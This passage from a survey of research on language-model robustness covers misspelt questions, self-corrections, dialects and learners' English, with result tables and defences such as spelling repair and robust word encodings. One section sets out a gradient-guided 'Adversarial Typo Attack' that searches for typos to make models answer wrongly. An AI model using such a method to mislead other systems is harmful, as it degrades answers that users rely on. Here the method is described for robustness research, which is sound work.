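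### Self-corrections in speech

People sometimes change their minds in the middle of a question when speaking to an assistant. *DISFL-QA* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tests how well models handle such questions. Trained linguists rewrote 11,825 questions from SQuAD 2.0 so that each contained a false start or a correction but kept its meaning. They used the passage that went with each question to make the discarded words misleading. A second group judged that 96.0% of the rewritten questions kept the original meaning and 88.5% sounded natural, and the linguists revised the rest.

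One question, "In what country is Normandy located?", became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy not Norse?" The model T5, which writes its answer instead of selecting text from the passage, correctly answered "France" to the original question but "Denmark" to the altered one. It seems to have answered the part that the speaker took back. According to the passage, the Normans descended from Norse raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway.

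| Model | Training questions | F1, original | F1, self-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | With and without answers | 77.5 | 57.8 |
| T5 | With and without answers | 89.6 | 61.6 |
| BERT | With answers only | 89.6 | 78.9 |
| T5 | With answers only | 93.7 | 80.4 |

The scores in the last two rows cover only questions that have an answer. The losses are again much larger for models that can decline to answer. T5 wrongly declined 71 answerable questions in their original form and 1,091 after the rewriting, while its wrong answers rose only from 150 to 168. Its score on questions without an answer rose from 87.7 to 90.1. Gupta and colleagues think the model mistakes self-corrected questions for unanswerable ones. This is plausible because a question that mentions both Norse and Normandy contains a detail that does not fit, as do many of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

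These losses are larger than ordinary speech would cause. More than 90% of the rewritten questions contain a correction or a restart, while more than half of the hesitations in a collection of telephone conversations are simple repetitions, which are easier to handle. The linguists also spent 2.5 minutes on each question, which gave them time to think of a misleading detail. Models can learn to follow such corrections. After further training on 7,182 of the rewritten questions, T5 scored 86.5 on the test set, about 3 points below its score on the originals.

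### Dialects and learners' English

Language models learn mostly from standard English, so a sentence such as "She always studying", which is grammatical in African American English, may be as unfamiliar to them as a mistake. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program to rewrite questions according to the grammar of six varieties of English, leaving the answer options and passages unchanged. The questions came from BoolQ, the science test SciQ, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

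GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models tested, lost little accuracy. With African American grammar, its accuracy fell by 1.9 points on BoolQ, 0.7 on SciQ and 2.3 on MMLU. Singaporean English lowered it the most on BoolQ and SciQ, by 3.1 and 1.6 points, and lowered it by 2.8 points on MMLU. Mistral 7B lost up to 5.6 points.

Pan and colleagues also report losses of up to about 20%, but these count only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, and so leave out answers that changed from wrong to right. With Singaporean grammar, the small model Gemma 2B lost 21.6% of its correct answers on MMLU, but its total score stayed at 34.1% because it gained as many as it lost. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so many of its answers must have been little better than guesses, and almost any edit would have changed some of them. GPT-4o mini lost 11.2% of its correct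 answers, or about 8 points, but its score fell by only 2.8 points, so it must have gained about 5 points on other questions.

They then applied one grammatical rule at a time. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase such as "in the 17th century" to the start of the question lowered it for every model. Three rules stood out: using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On the questions where one of these rules applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost with the full dialect. Using "it" for "there" probably lowers accuracy because it can change the apparent meaning. If "is there a bridge to the island" becomes "is it a bridge to the island", a reader who does not know the dialect may wonder what "it" refers to.

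A program rewrote the questions, so they may differ from what speakers of these dialects would type. Pan and colleagues mention another study in which models did worse on texts that speakers of African American English wrote than on texts from this program. The program also leaves out the typos that real users make.

Learners' English seems to lower scores more than dialects do. *Trans-EnV* (2025) tests seven larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, on standard questions, dialect versions, and versions that imitate learners at several levels. The largest drop was 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for learners' English. On average, dialects lowered scores by 1.3% on questions that test knowledge and 4.7% on questions that require reasoning, while learners' English lowered them by 10.9% and 22.6%. Models with strong reasoning abilities had smaller drops. Some of the larger drops may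 be due to the questions rather than the models, because a beginner's version of a complicated question can leave out or blur a detail that the answer depends on.

Experiments on writing tasks can show in more detail which features of learners' English matter. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started from about 174,000 real chatbot requests. They had a language model translate the Chinese ones into English of varying quality, with separate levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). The resulting collection, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions. They gave 5,000 of these to 34 models with downloadable weights and had another language model rate the replies from 1 to 5.

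Raising one of these levels by a point was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality, while a model ten times larger gained about 0.21 points. Content and mechanics had more effect than vocabulary and grammar. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. The models rarely copied spelling or grammatical mistakes into their own text, but a poorly organised request tended to get a poorly organised reply. The ratings are a rough measure, since they correlated at 0.55 with two people's ratings of 100 replies.

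All the requests in FABLE ask for writing, such as summaries, letters, translations and stories, so its results apply only indirectly to question answering. A small error in the request may make a letter slightly worse and lower its rating by a fraction of a point, whereas a question about a date has a right answer, and the error either changes the model's answer or does not.

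## How large language models answer misspelt questions

Large language models are trained on text that contains many misspelt words, and most of their answers stay the same when a question contains a typo. Their scores still fall by between a fraction of a point and more than 15 points, depending on the experiment. The models in these experiments are weaker than the best ones of 2026. Most have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), and the most recent ones from a leading company date from August 2025.

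### Eighteen open models on five tasks

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo, their program that imitates a typist's mistakes, to test 18 models that anyone can download. The models came from three families: Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both released in 2025, and OLMo 2, released in late 2024 and 2025. They tested three sizes from each family, between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and two versions of each size: a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. They put typos into the test items but not into the instructions.

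All three families did worse as the number of typos rose. At a typo rate of 10%, or one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, fell from just over 50 to about 45. Some of these typos may have been in the passage that comes with each question. Their score on MGSM, a set of multilingual school maths problems, fell from about 40 to about 27 at a typo rate of 70%. On XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a typo rate of 10% made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt step-by-step reasoning more than classification.

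Guessing may explain part of this contrast. XNLI has only three possible labels, so a model guessing at random would get about a third of the items right, but it would get almost no maths problems right. Maths scores therefore have further to fall. The table gives the scores of one instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, French, German and Hindi.

| Task | Typo rate 10% | Typo rate 70% | Points lost | Score from guessing |
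|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 43.2 | 12.6 | 33 |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 61.9 | 14.7 | 25 |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 43.4 | 31.3 | 12.2 | 25 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 53.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 | near 0 |

The model lost a similar number of points on all four tasks. This loss was more than half of its lead over guessing on XNLI and just over a quarter of its score on maths. For this model at least, maths was not clearly the most fragile task.

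MulTypo's errors may also be milder than real ones. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with errors from WikiTypos, a collection of real edits from Wikipedia's revision history, and with a simpler program that doesn't account for keyboard layout. They say MulTypo's effect generally lies between the other two, but in their scores it was milder than WikiTypos in 13 of 15 comparisons. The largest gap was on maths at a typo rate of 70%, where Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8 with MulTypo and 16.4 with WikiTypos. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which would make a maths problem harder for anyone.

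Larger models did not always handle typos better. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative loss in score shrank steadily from the smallest Gemma model to the largest. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, while the middle one lost 8.2%. The largest Qwen model lost more points than the smallest (about 2.9 against 1.7) because it started from a higher score.

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses from typos. The instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 on maths at a typo rate of 40%, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning uses clean requests and so does not prepare a model for untidy ones. Scores of the Gemma and Qwen models also rose with up to three solved examples before each item, but the gap between clean and misspelt items stayed about the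 same.

The language of the question mattered more. At a typo rate of 10%, the Gemma models' average score in Russian fell from 57.3 to 50.5. In English it rose from 56.4 to 57.5, so differences of about a point in these figures are probably noise. The Qwen models lost 17.5% of their score in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Models generally did better in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have a lot of text on the web. Russian also has a lot of web text, but Gemma and OLMo lost more in Russian than in any of the other seven languages compared.

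Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the Qwen models on 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, most of all in Bengali and Russian. With only 60 problems per language, though, a single answer changes the score by 1.7 points.

### The same exam questions in three studies

Suresh and colleagues, who trained a small model on stories without typos, found much larger losses. They also put typos into the exam questions of MMLU and tested three larger models. Their program swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed capital letters, but it left digits unchanged. They added no typos to the instructions or to the solved examples they gave Llama, and they do not say whether the answer options could contain typos.

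| Model | Released | Clean questions | Typos in 5% of words | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 66.7 | 51.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 82.1 | 74.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 4.8 |

A typo rate of 5% means two misspelt words in a 40-word question, so these are very large losses. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when the typo rate rose from 0 to 5%, but only 6.1 more when it rose from 5% to 75%. This is odd because, if each typo did some harm, most of the loss should come from the many typos added later.

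One possible explanation is that models recognise questions from MMLU, an old and widely copied test, and recall the answers. A single typo might be enough to prevent that. Suresh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training. With typos in 75% of words, Llama's score fell from 53.7% to 46.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 65.3% to 59.5%. Llama's loss of 7.4 points is about half of what it lost on the original test with typos in 5% of words.

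Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because two other studies found much smaller losses on the original MMLU. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from Llama 2 (2023) to Phi-4 (late 2024). It put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and left the answer options clean. Phi-3.5 mini lost most on MMLU, with a drop of 10.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, lost a similar amount. Gan and colleagues put four random typos into each question. Gemma 7B's score fell from 53.5 to 53.4, and Vicuna 33B's from 59.2 to 57.9.

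It is hard to see why two typos would lower Llama's score by 15.7 points if typos in half the words lower it by about 10%. The clean and misspelt runs in the study by Suresh and colleagues may have differed in some other way. Until someone repeats the experiment, the smaller figures are a safer guide to how a typo or two affects an exam score.

Kodavali and Singh also found that the effect of typos depends on the test. On MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, Phi-4 lost 9.8%, while Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B improved slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, two small Gemma models scored better with typos than without. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, there was no clear pattern. Kodavali and Singh think the difficulty of GPQA's questions hides the effect of the typos. Small models get few of these questions right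 even without typos, so typos can't lower their scores much and may even change a wrong guess to a right one by chance.

The researchers suggest that the Phi models did badly because they learned mostly from synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typos. This is plausible, but the study has no comparison that could test it. When the researchers repeated the corruption on MMLU with three random seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points, so changes of about a point mean little. Changing the answer options often mattered more than misspelling the question. On most of the tests, scores fell most when the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the right answer.

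### What a sparse autoencoder measures

Suresh and colleagues also looked for signs of typos inside Llama 3.1 8B. After each layer, the model holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder describes each such vector with a few features, in this case chosen from a list of 65,536. If $x$ is the model's vector, the autoencoder computes

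$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

Here $z$ contains one number per feature, and ReLU sets all negative numbers to zero. The matrix $D$ turns the active features back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is large when the approximation is poor. The second is a constant times the sum of the feature values, and it pushes most of those values to zero. A well-trained autoencoder needs few features and makes small errors on familiar text, but on unfamiliar text it needs more features, makes larger errors, or both.

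The researchers used an autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama's 32 layers that another team had trained on chatbot conversations. The number of active features rose with the number of typos, by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF. To combine the two warning signs, they define an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

The first part is the autoencoder's error divided by $s$, its typical error in training. The second part adds up the active features, giving more weight to those with a smaller $p_i$, the share of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 20% has a weight of 1.4.

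Typos raised this score in both models tested. In the small model trained on clean stories, the average rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words contained a typo. In Llama, it rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words did, but the scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more. Llama's training data probably contained many typos, so misspelt text differs less from what it was trained on. The score could help a program spot misspelt input before the model answers. In the small model, it ranked a story with typos in 20% of its words above a clean one 81.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a common measure based on the model's uncertainty.

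Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious" and think that they distract the model, but some may help it. Tsuji and colleagues found neurons that respond to typos and linked more activity in some of them to correct answers. Counting an autoencoder's active features does not distinguish those that confuse the model from those that help it to recognise the intended word. A higher score therefore indicates that the text is unusual for the model, but not that its answer will be wrong.

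### Typing in Japanese

In Japanese, pressing a wrong key can produce a different word, but most typo programs assume it produces a wrong letter. People usually type the sounds of a word in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor converts them into Japanese characters. Typing *sanka* gives the word for "participation", but *sanak* gives two unrelated characters followed by a stray *k*. Typing *nosetu* instead of *noseru* ("place on") gives a different word. A user who types correctly may still choose the wrong suggestion, because *sanka* is also the sound of the word for "oxidation".

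Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, imitated five such errors. They tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, most of them adapted to Japanese. The largest were GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and two Japanese versions of it. They used 128 multiple-choice questions from each of three Japanese tests, covering school and university subjects (JMMLU), common sense (JCommonsenseQA) and Japanese culture (JamC-QA). They added errors only to the questions, leaving the answer options and five solved examples unchanged. The table gives the average over all models and tests.

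| Error | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9 |
| Two letters swapped before conversion | *sanka* becomes *sanak* | 56.2 |
| One letter replaced before conversion | *noseru* becomes *nosetu* | 54.2 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "participation" becomes "oxidation" | 60.5 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | part of "minecraft" becomes Japanese characters | 60.9 |
| Letters or digits in the wrong width | "AI" in wide characters | 61.0 |

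The first two errors lowered every model's average score. The other three had almost no effect, even though a word with the same sound can change the meaning completely. For instance, a question that should have begun "As of 2024" contained the word for "original sin", which sounds the same as the word for "at present". The model still identified which Nintendo console the question was about, because the rest of the sentence was intact.

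Some of the effects may be small because the errors changed few questions. The program could replace a word with a homophone only if the word was on a prepared list, and it could put English words or digits into the wrong form only in questions that contained them. Several models scored exactly the same on the common-sense test with and without these errors, as would be expected if most of the questions had not changed.

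The result for a single model on a single test is very uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on JMMLU fell from 88.3% to 79.7% when the program replaced letters, or from 113 to 102 correct answers out of 128. If the errors only turned right answers into wrong ones, the margin of error on this 8.6-point loss is about 5 points. If they also turned some wrong answers into right ones, the margin is larger. For example, if 21 answers became wrong and 10 became right, it is about 8.4 points, and the loss is barely distinguishable from chance. Mibayashi and Ohshima do not report how many answers changed in each direction.

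Harmless errors also give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Writing letters and digits in wide characters should make almost no difference, but with this change GPT-OSS-20B answered three fewer JMMLU questions correctly, and one of its Japanese versions answered five more correctly. A loss of 11 is only somewhat larger than these changes. The evidence is stronger for the three tests combined, where GPT-OSS-20B went from 272 correct answers out of 384 to 236, a drop well beyond what chance would explain.

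The average loss of 6.7 points from replaced letters is probably higher than Japanese users would experience. Someone typing Japanese sees the converted text on the screen and can easily notice a stray Latin letter in the middle of a word. A wrong word with the same sound looks like normal text, so it is more likely to remain, but those errors did little harm. The program also replaced letters with any other vowel or consonant, not only with neighbouring keys, as when it turned *tango* ("word") into *hango*.

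### Typos chosen by a search

The experiments above place typos at random. In 2024, Gan and colleagues instead searched for the typos that do most harm, using models from 2023 and early 2024 with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, which they call the Adversarial Typo Attack, works as follows:

1. It chooses a reply that the model should not give, namely a refusal to answer. For a question $Q$ and this target reply $T$, it computes the loss $L = -\log p(T \mid Q)$, which falls as the refusal becomes more probable. If the probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6.
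2. It computes the gradient of this loss and picks the words with the largest gradients.
3. It draws one of these words and one of its letters at random, and makes one of four errors there. It may hit a neighbouring key, double the letter, leave it out or add a space. It repeats this many times from the same question to get a batch of candidates.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
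5. It starts again from this version, and stops after a set number of typos.

A fixed refusal is a convenient target because it suits any question, but the aim is to make the model answer wrongly. The wrong answers that Gan and colleagues show contain ordinary reasoning mistakes. In one problem, "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas". The model then confused the number of novels Regina wrote this year with the number she wrote last year, and every later step built on the mistake.

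The table shows the accuracy of four models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The search for typos used Mistral 7B, and the other three models received the typos found for Mistral.

| Model | No typos | 1 typo | 2 typos | 4 typos | 8 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, June 2023) | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
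| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Eight typos made Mistral lose more than half of its correct answers, while GPT-4 lost about 8%. Gan and colleagues chose the typos using Mistral's gradients and reused them on GPT-4, whose gradients nobody outside OpenAI can compute, so GPT-4 might lose more to typos chosen specifically for it. The figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from only 100 problems. The researchers ran each test three times and found standard deviations of about a point, but these measure only how much the answers vary on the same 100 problems. Another 100 problems might give a different result, and a fall from 88 to 84 could be due to chance.

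Gan and colleagues interpret GPT-4's small losses as evidence of human-level comprehension. They also conclude that people would hardly notice the typos, based on a measure of overlap between the original and misspelt questions, which stayed above 0.8 (1 means identical). They did not ask any people. Some of the typos they print are easy to see. With eight typos, the answer option "Measurable" became "Me aaurable". In a question about the price of dried beef, "jerky" became "jer kg", where "kg" looks like a unit of weight.

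These examples also show that the search edited answer options as well as questions. Misspelt options may therefore account for some of the loss on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. With eight typos, Mistral's score fell from 54.6 to 42.7 on MMLU and from 50.0 to 34.6 on BBH.

The search added spaces more often than it made any other error. A space in the middle of a word changes the tokens more than most typos do, and Gan and colleagues suggest that such spaces are rare in training data. Nearly half of the words the search edited were nouns, and fewer than 3% were determiners such as "the". This fits the idea that models depend most on content words, but nouns are also common in these questions, and the researchers do not compare nouns' share of the edits with their share of the text.

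### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning may detect a typo and correct it before answering. Suresh and colleagues report that most of the written reasoning of GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, suggested that it had detected the typo, but its score on MMLU still fell by 4.8 points. This was the smallest drop among the three models, but GPT-5 nano's errors increased the most proportionally, by 55%, compared with 47% for Llama and 41% for GPT-4o mini.

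This is weak evidence that noticing a typo does not help. The reasoning mentioned the typo in most cases, but the researchers do not say whether it did so when the model went from a right answer to a wrong one. The model may have corrected the typos it noticed and failed on the others. The comparison with other studies also suggests that the loss on MMLU is too high for some other reason, and if so, GPT-5 nano's figure may be too high as well.

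Reasoning did not protect the models in the Japanese study either. GPT-OSS-20B and its two Japanese versions, which reason before they answer, lost an average of 8.4 points when the program replaced letters, compared with about 6.2 for the other eight models. The difference was clearest on the common-sense questions, where one version of GPT-OSS fell from 93.8% to 68.0%.

The length limit may be part of the cause. Mibayashi and Ohshima let these models write up to 1,024 tokens, because they sometimes fail to reach an answer within a shorter limit. If a garbled word makes a model reason for longer, it may reach the limit before it answers. An experiment without the limit would show whether the model misunderstood the question or only failed to finish.

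Typos probably affect the strongest models of 2026 less, but the experiments described here did not include them. The closest evidence is a consistency test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models from leading providers 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%.

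*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam that asks easy questions in several versions, which differ in wording, objects or layout. The article does not list spelling among the changes, so the exam is not a typo test, but it shows how such a test could go wrong. Even without typos, the best models sometimes answer one version of a question correctly and fail another. This is partly because a model that fails 3% of questions can fail at least one question in up to 12% of groups of four versions. Researchers who compare one clean question with one misspelt version would count some of these ordinary failures as effects of the typo.

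Most of the remaining failures also have little to do with spelling, because 73% of the wrong answers involved reading pictures. Strong models make few mistakes on easy written questions, so a typo test on them needs a lot of questions. Suppose a model gets 2% of clean questions wrong and typos double that. In a test with 128 questions, like each of the three in the Japanese study, wrong answers would rise from about 3 to about 5, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 questions, they would rise from 100 to 200, and the effect would be obvious.

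### Systems that search first

Many question-answering systems search for relevant passages before a model writes the answer, and a typo can disrupt that search. If the question is "Which river flows through Vienma?", a search that matches exact words finds nothing for "Vienma", and the remaining words fit pages about hundreds of rivers. A neural search system turns the question into a vector and can still find similar passages, but the misspelt name changes the vector, which can make the results less relevant.

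The BERT-based system that Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested found a passage with the answer for 78.2% of clean questions, 64.0% of those with typos in random words and 53.4% of those with typos in the key phrases. If the model that reads these passages gave the right answer 80% of the time when the answer was there, and never when it was not, its accuracy would be 62.6% on clean questions, 51.2% with typos in random words and 42.7% with typos in the key phrases. The drop of up to about 20 points would come entirely from the system finding fewer passages with the answer.

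A large language model may do better than this because it can sometimes answer from memory when the search fails. It may also do worse if it bases its answer on a passage about the wrong city. Recognising that "Vienma" means Vienna does not help if the system has already searched for the misspelt name and nothing prompts it to search again.

The passages can contain errors as well, especially if the system searches transcripts of meetings or calls. Suresh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Spoken-SQuAD, which keeps the SQuAD questions but replaces the passages with a speech recogniser's transcripts of them. The model's EM was 60.0 with the original passages and 49.5 with the transcripts, so errors in the passages alone lowered it by 10.5 points.

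Suresh and colleagues then trained the model further on 5,000 pairs of passages to make the autoencoder's features for each transcript resemble those for clean text. EM on the transcripts rose to 58.3, which they describe as nearly closing the gap to the original model's score on clean passages. But EM on the clean passages rose almost as much, to 67.9, so the gap between the two kinds of passage only shrank from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at SQuAD in general rather than at handling errors.

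## Correcting the question, training on errors and reading by character

Developers have three main ways to protect a model from typos. They can correct the question before the model receives it, train the model on questions with errors, or build a model that reads letters or bytes instead of words and word pieces. Each recovers some of the correct answers lost to errors, but several also lower the score on questions without errors.

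### Repairing a question from its passage

For NoiseQA, Ravichander and colleagues wrote a repair program that uses the passage as its dictionary:

1. It picks out the question words that don't occur in the passage and treats them as possible errors.
2. It compares each of them with the words of the passage. The measure is the character error rate, which is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the word.
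3. If the closest passage word has a rate below 0.5, the program puts that word into the question.

The program corrects "provnces" to "provinces" because it needs one more letter, a rate of 1/9, or about 0.11. One version checks only nouns and adjectives, and another checks only names.

On the questions that people had retyped, BERT's F1 rose from 81.84 to 82.60 with the first version and to 82.22 with the second. Typos had lowered BERT's F1 by 2.8 points on these questions, so the better version recovered about a quarter of the loss. Neither version lowered the score on clean questions. They hardly helped with errors from speech or translation, where the wrong word is often very different from the right one. For example, turning "Santa's" back into "Panthers" takes four changes in eight letters, a rate of exactly 0.5, so the program would not correct it.

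The main danger of this method, which the test could not reveal, is that it can change a question into a different one that the passage answers. Suppose someone asks about the western provinces of an empire and the passage mentions only the eastern ones. "Western" and "eastern" differ by two letters out of seven, a rate of 0.29, so the program would replace "western" with "eastern", and the user would get a confident reply to a question they had not asked. Every question in NoiseQA has an answer in its passage, so such cases hardly arise there, but they would arise among the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0.

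The program also needs the passage in advance, so Ravichander and colleagues consider it reasonable for questions about a manual or a policy document but unsuitable for a system that first has to search for its passages.

### Spelling checkers and rare names

An ordinary spelling checker, which doesn't use the passage, raised BERT's F1 on the retyped questions by 1.41 points, half of what BERT had lost to typos. For spoken questions, the most useful correction was adding a question mark to the end of each transcript. This raised F1 by 6.52 points, more than a third of the 17.5 points BERT had lost to speech recognition.

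A checker can damage a question when the right word is missing from its dictionary. SQuAD contains the typo "beriods" for "beroids", a type of comb jelly. A checker without "beroids" in its dictionary would probably suggest "periods", which is one letter away from the typo but changes the question's meaning. It might also change "beroids" when it is spelt correctly. Names, technical terms and foreign words are most at risk, and they are often the words that connect a question to its passage. The checker used on SberQuAD often flagged rare words by mistake. The passage-based repair is safer here because "beroids" is probably in the passage.

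In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tried to handle misspelled words better by putting a small neural network, a word recogniser, in front of the model. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It then uses the surrounding words to predict which of 10,000 known words the writer meant. They trained it on film reviews in which a program had corrupted the words.

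About 5% of the words in their test reviews never occurred in the training reviews, so the recogniser could not have learned them. They tried three ways of handling a word that it did not know:

- leave the word as the user typed it;
- replace it with a neutral word, "a";
- pass it to a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews with 78,470 different words.

When every longer word contained an error, the recogniser got 10.2% of all words wrong with the first option, 10.6% with the second and 6.9% with the third. An ordinary spelling checker got 11.2% wrong. Using the larger recogniser for everything gave 8.7%, which was worse than the third option. Its bigger dictionary covered more rare words but also gave it more ways to mistake a common one.

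Pruthi and colleagues tested the defence against a program that tried every possible one-letter edit until BERT misjudged a review. These edits lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the recogniser brought it back to 75%. The recogniser that restored the most words did not always protect BERT best, because an attacker benefits when different typos produce different outputs. If ten typos of a word reach BERT as ten different strings, the attacker has ten chances to mislead it, but only one if the recogniser turns them all into "a".

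This trade-off is much less attractive for questions. A review usually contains several words that reveal the writer's opinion, so replacing one with "a" may do little harm, but replacing the place name in a question can leave it with no answer, as in "Which river flows through a?" Pruthi and colleagues tested only sentiment and paraphrase detection, and the neutral word would probably do worse in question answering than their results suggest.

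### One code for a word and its typos

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, gave up on finding the right word. Their program maps a word and its typos to the same code, and BERT trains and answers on the coded text. It works as follows:

1. The program takes the 100,000 most frequent words and looks for pairs that a single typo could turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" are such a pair, because both can become "aut".
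2. It starts with every word in a group of its own and keeps merging groups as long as this improves a score, described below.
3. It replaces each word with the most frequent word of its group.
4. It treats a string that is not on the list as a typo of the most frequent word it could have come from. "Aet" could be "at" or "abet", so it gets the code for "at". If the string is not a typo of any listed word, BERT receives its token for a hidden word.

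The score balances two goals:

$$\Phi = \gamma \, \text{Fid} + (1 - \gamma) \, \text{Stab}, \qquad \text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w) \, |B(w)|$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, and $|B(w)|$ is the number of different codes that $w$ and its typos can receive. Stab is highest when each word shares a single code with all its typos. Fid measures how much of the text the coding preserves, and it falls when several frequent words share a code. With $\gamma = 1$ every word keeps its own code, and with $\gamma = 0$ all words linked by shared typos get the same code. Jones and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.3$.

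The codes make it possible to check the worst case exactly. If every word may contain one typo, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspelt versions, far too many to test one by one. After coding, only a few versions remain, often just one, so a program can run BERT on all of them.

The table gives accuracy on six classification tasks. In one of them, QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a SQuAD question. The scores under attack for the first three systems come from a limited search for harmful typos, so their true worst-case accuracy is lower.

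| System | All six, no typos | All six, attacked | QNLI, no typos | QNLI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| BERT trained on typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | 87.4 | 10.7 |
| Word recogniser, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| Codes, then BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 71.9 |

The codes give by far the best protection, but they lowered scores by 10 points on text without typos. The word recogniser, when it replaced unknown words with "a", lowered them by 8. These are large losses for ordinary users, whose typos do much less harm than an attacker's. BERT lost only 2.8 points of F1 on the retyped questions in NoiseQA, so with either system it would probably lose more correct answers than it gained.

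Codes would cause further problems for an extractive model. Two rare names in a passage could both become the token for a hidden word, and the model could no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues did not test tasks where the answer is a span of text.

### Restoring French text and adjusting confidence

Recent language models lose less accuracy to typos, so a correction has less to recover and its mistakes matter more. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the French benchmark, tests this on six Qwen and Gemma models with 3,360 multiple-choice questions. A program had removed apostrophes or accents, or replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. To correct these errors, the researchers used the first suggestion of LanguageTool, a free grammar and spelling checker, but only if it restored an apostrophe or accents, or replaced a single letter with a neighbouring one on a French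 keyboard.

With errors in 5% to 10% of the words, the correction raised accuracy for all six models, by 0.21 to 0.92 points. The largest gain was for Qwen3 8B, where the errors had lowered accuracy by 1.79 points and the correction recovered about half of that. It made 83 of the model's wrong answers right and 52 of its right answers wrong. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 87 and 80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions without errors, the correction changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

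The damage is this low because the checker's rules are strict and match the errors that the program had made. The checker could correct a letter mistyped as its neighbour on the keyboard, but not a missing letter or two swapped ones. On Yahoo! Answers, missing and swapped letters were far more common than wrong neighbouring keys. A checker for real users would need looser rules, which would damage more names.

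Deleting the misspelt words is an even simpler correction, but for all six models it gave the right option a smaller average lead over the best wrong one than leaving them in did.

The researchers also adjusted the models' confidence. If $s_y$ is a model's score for option $y$, the adjusted probability is

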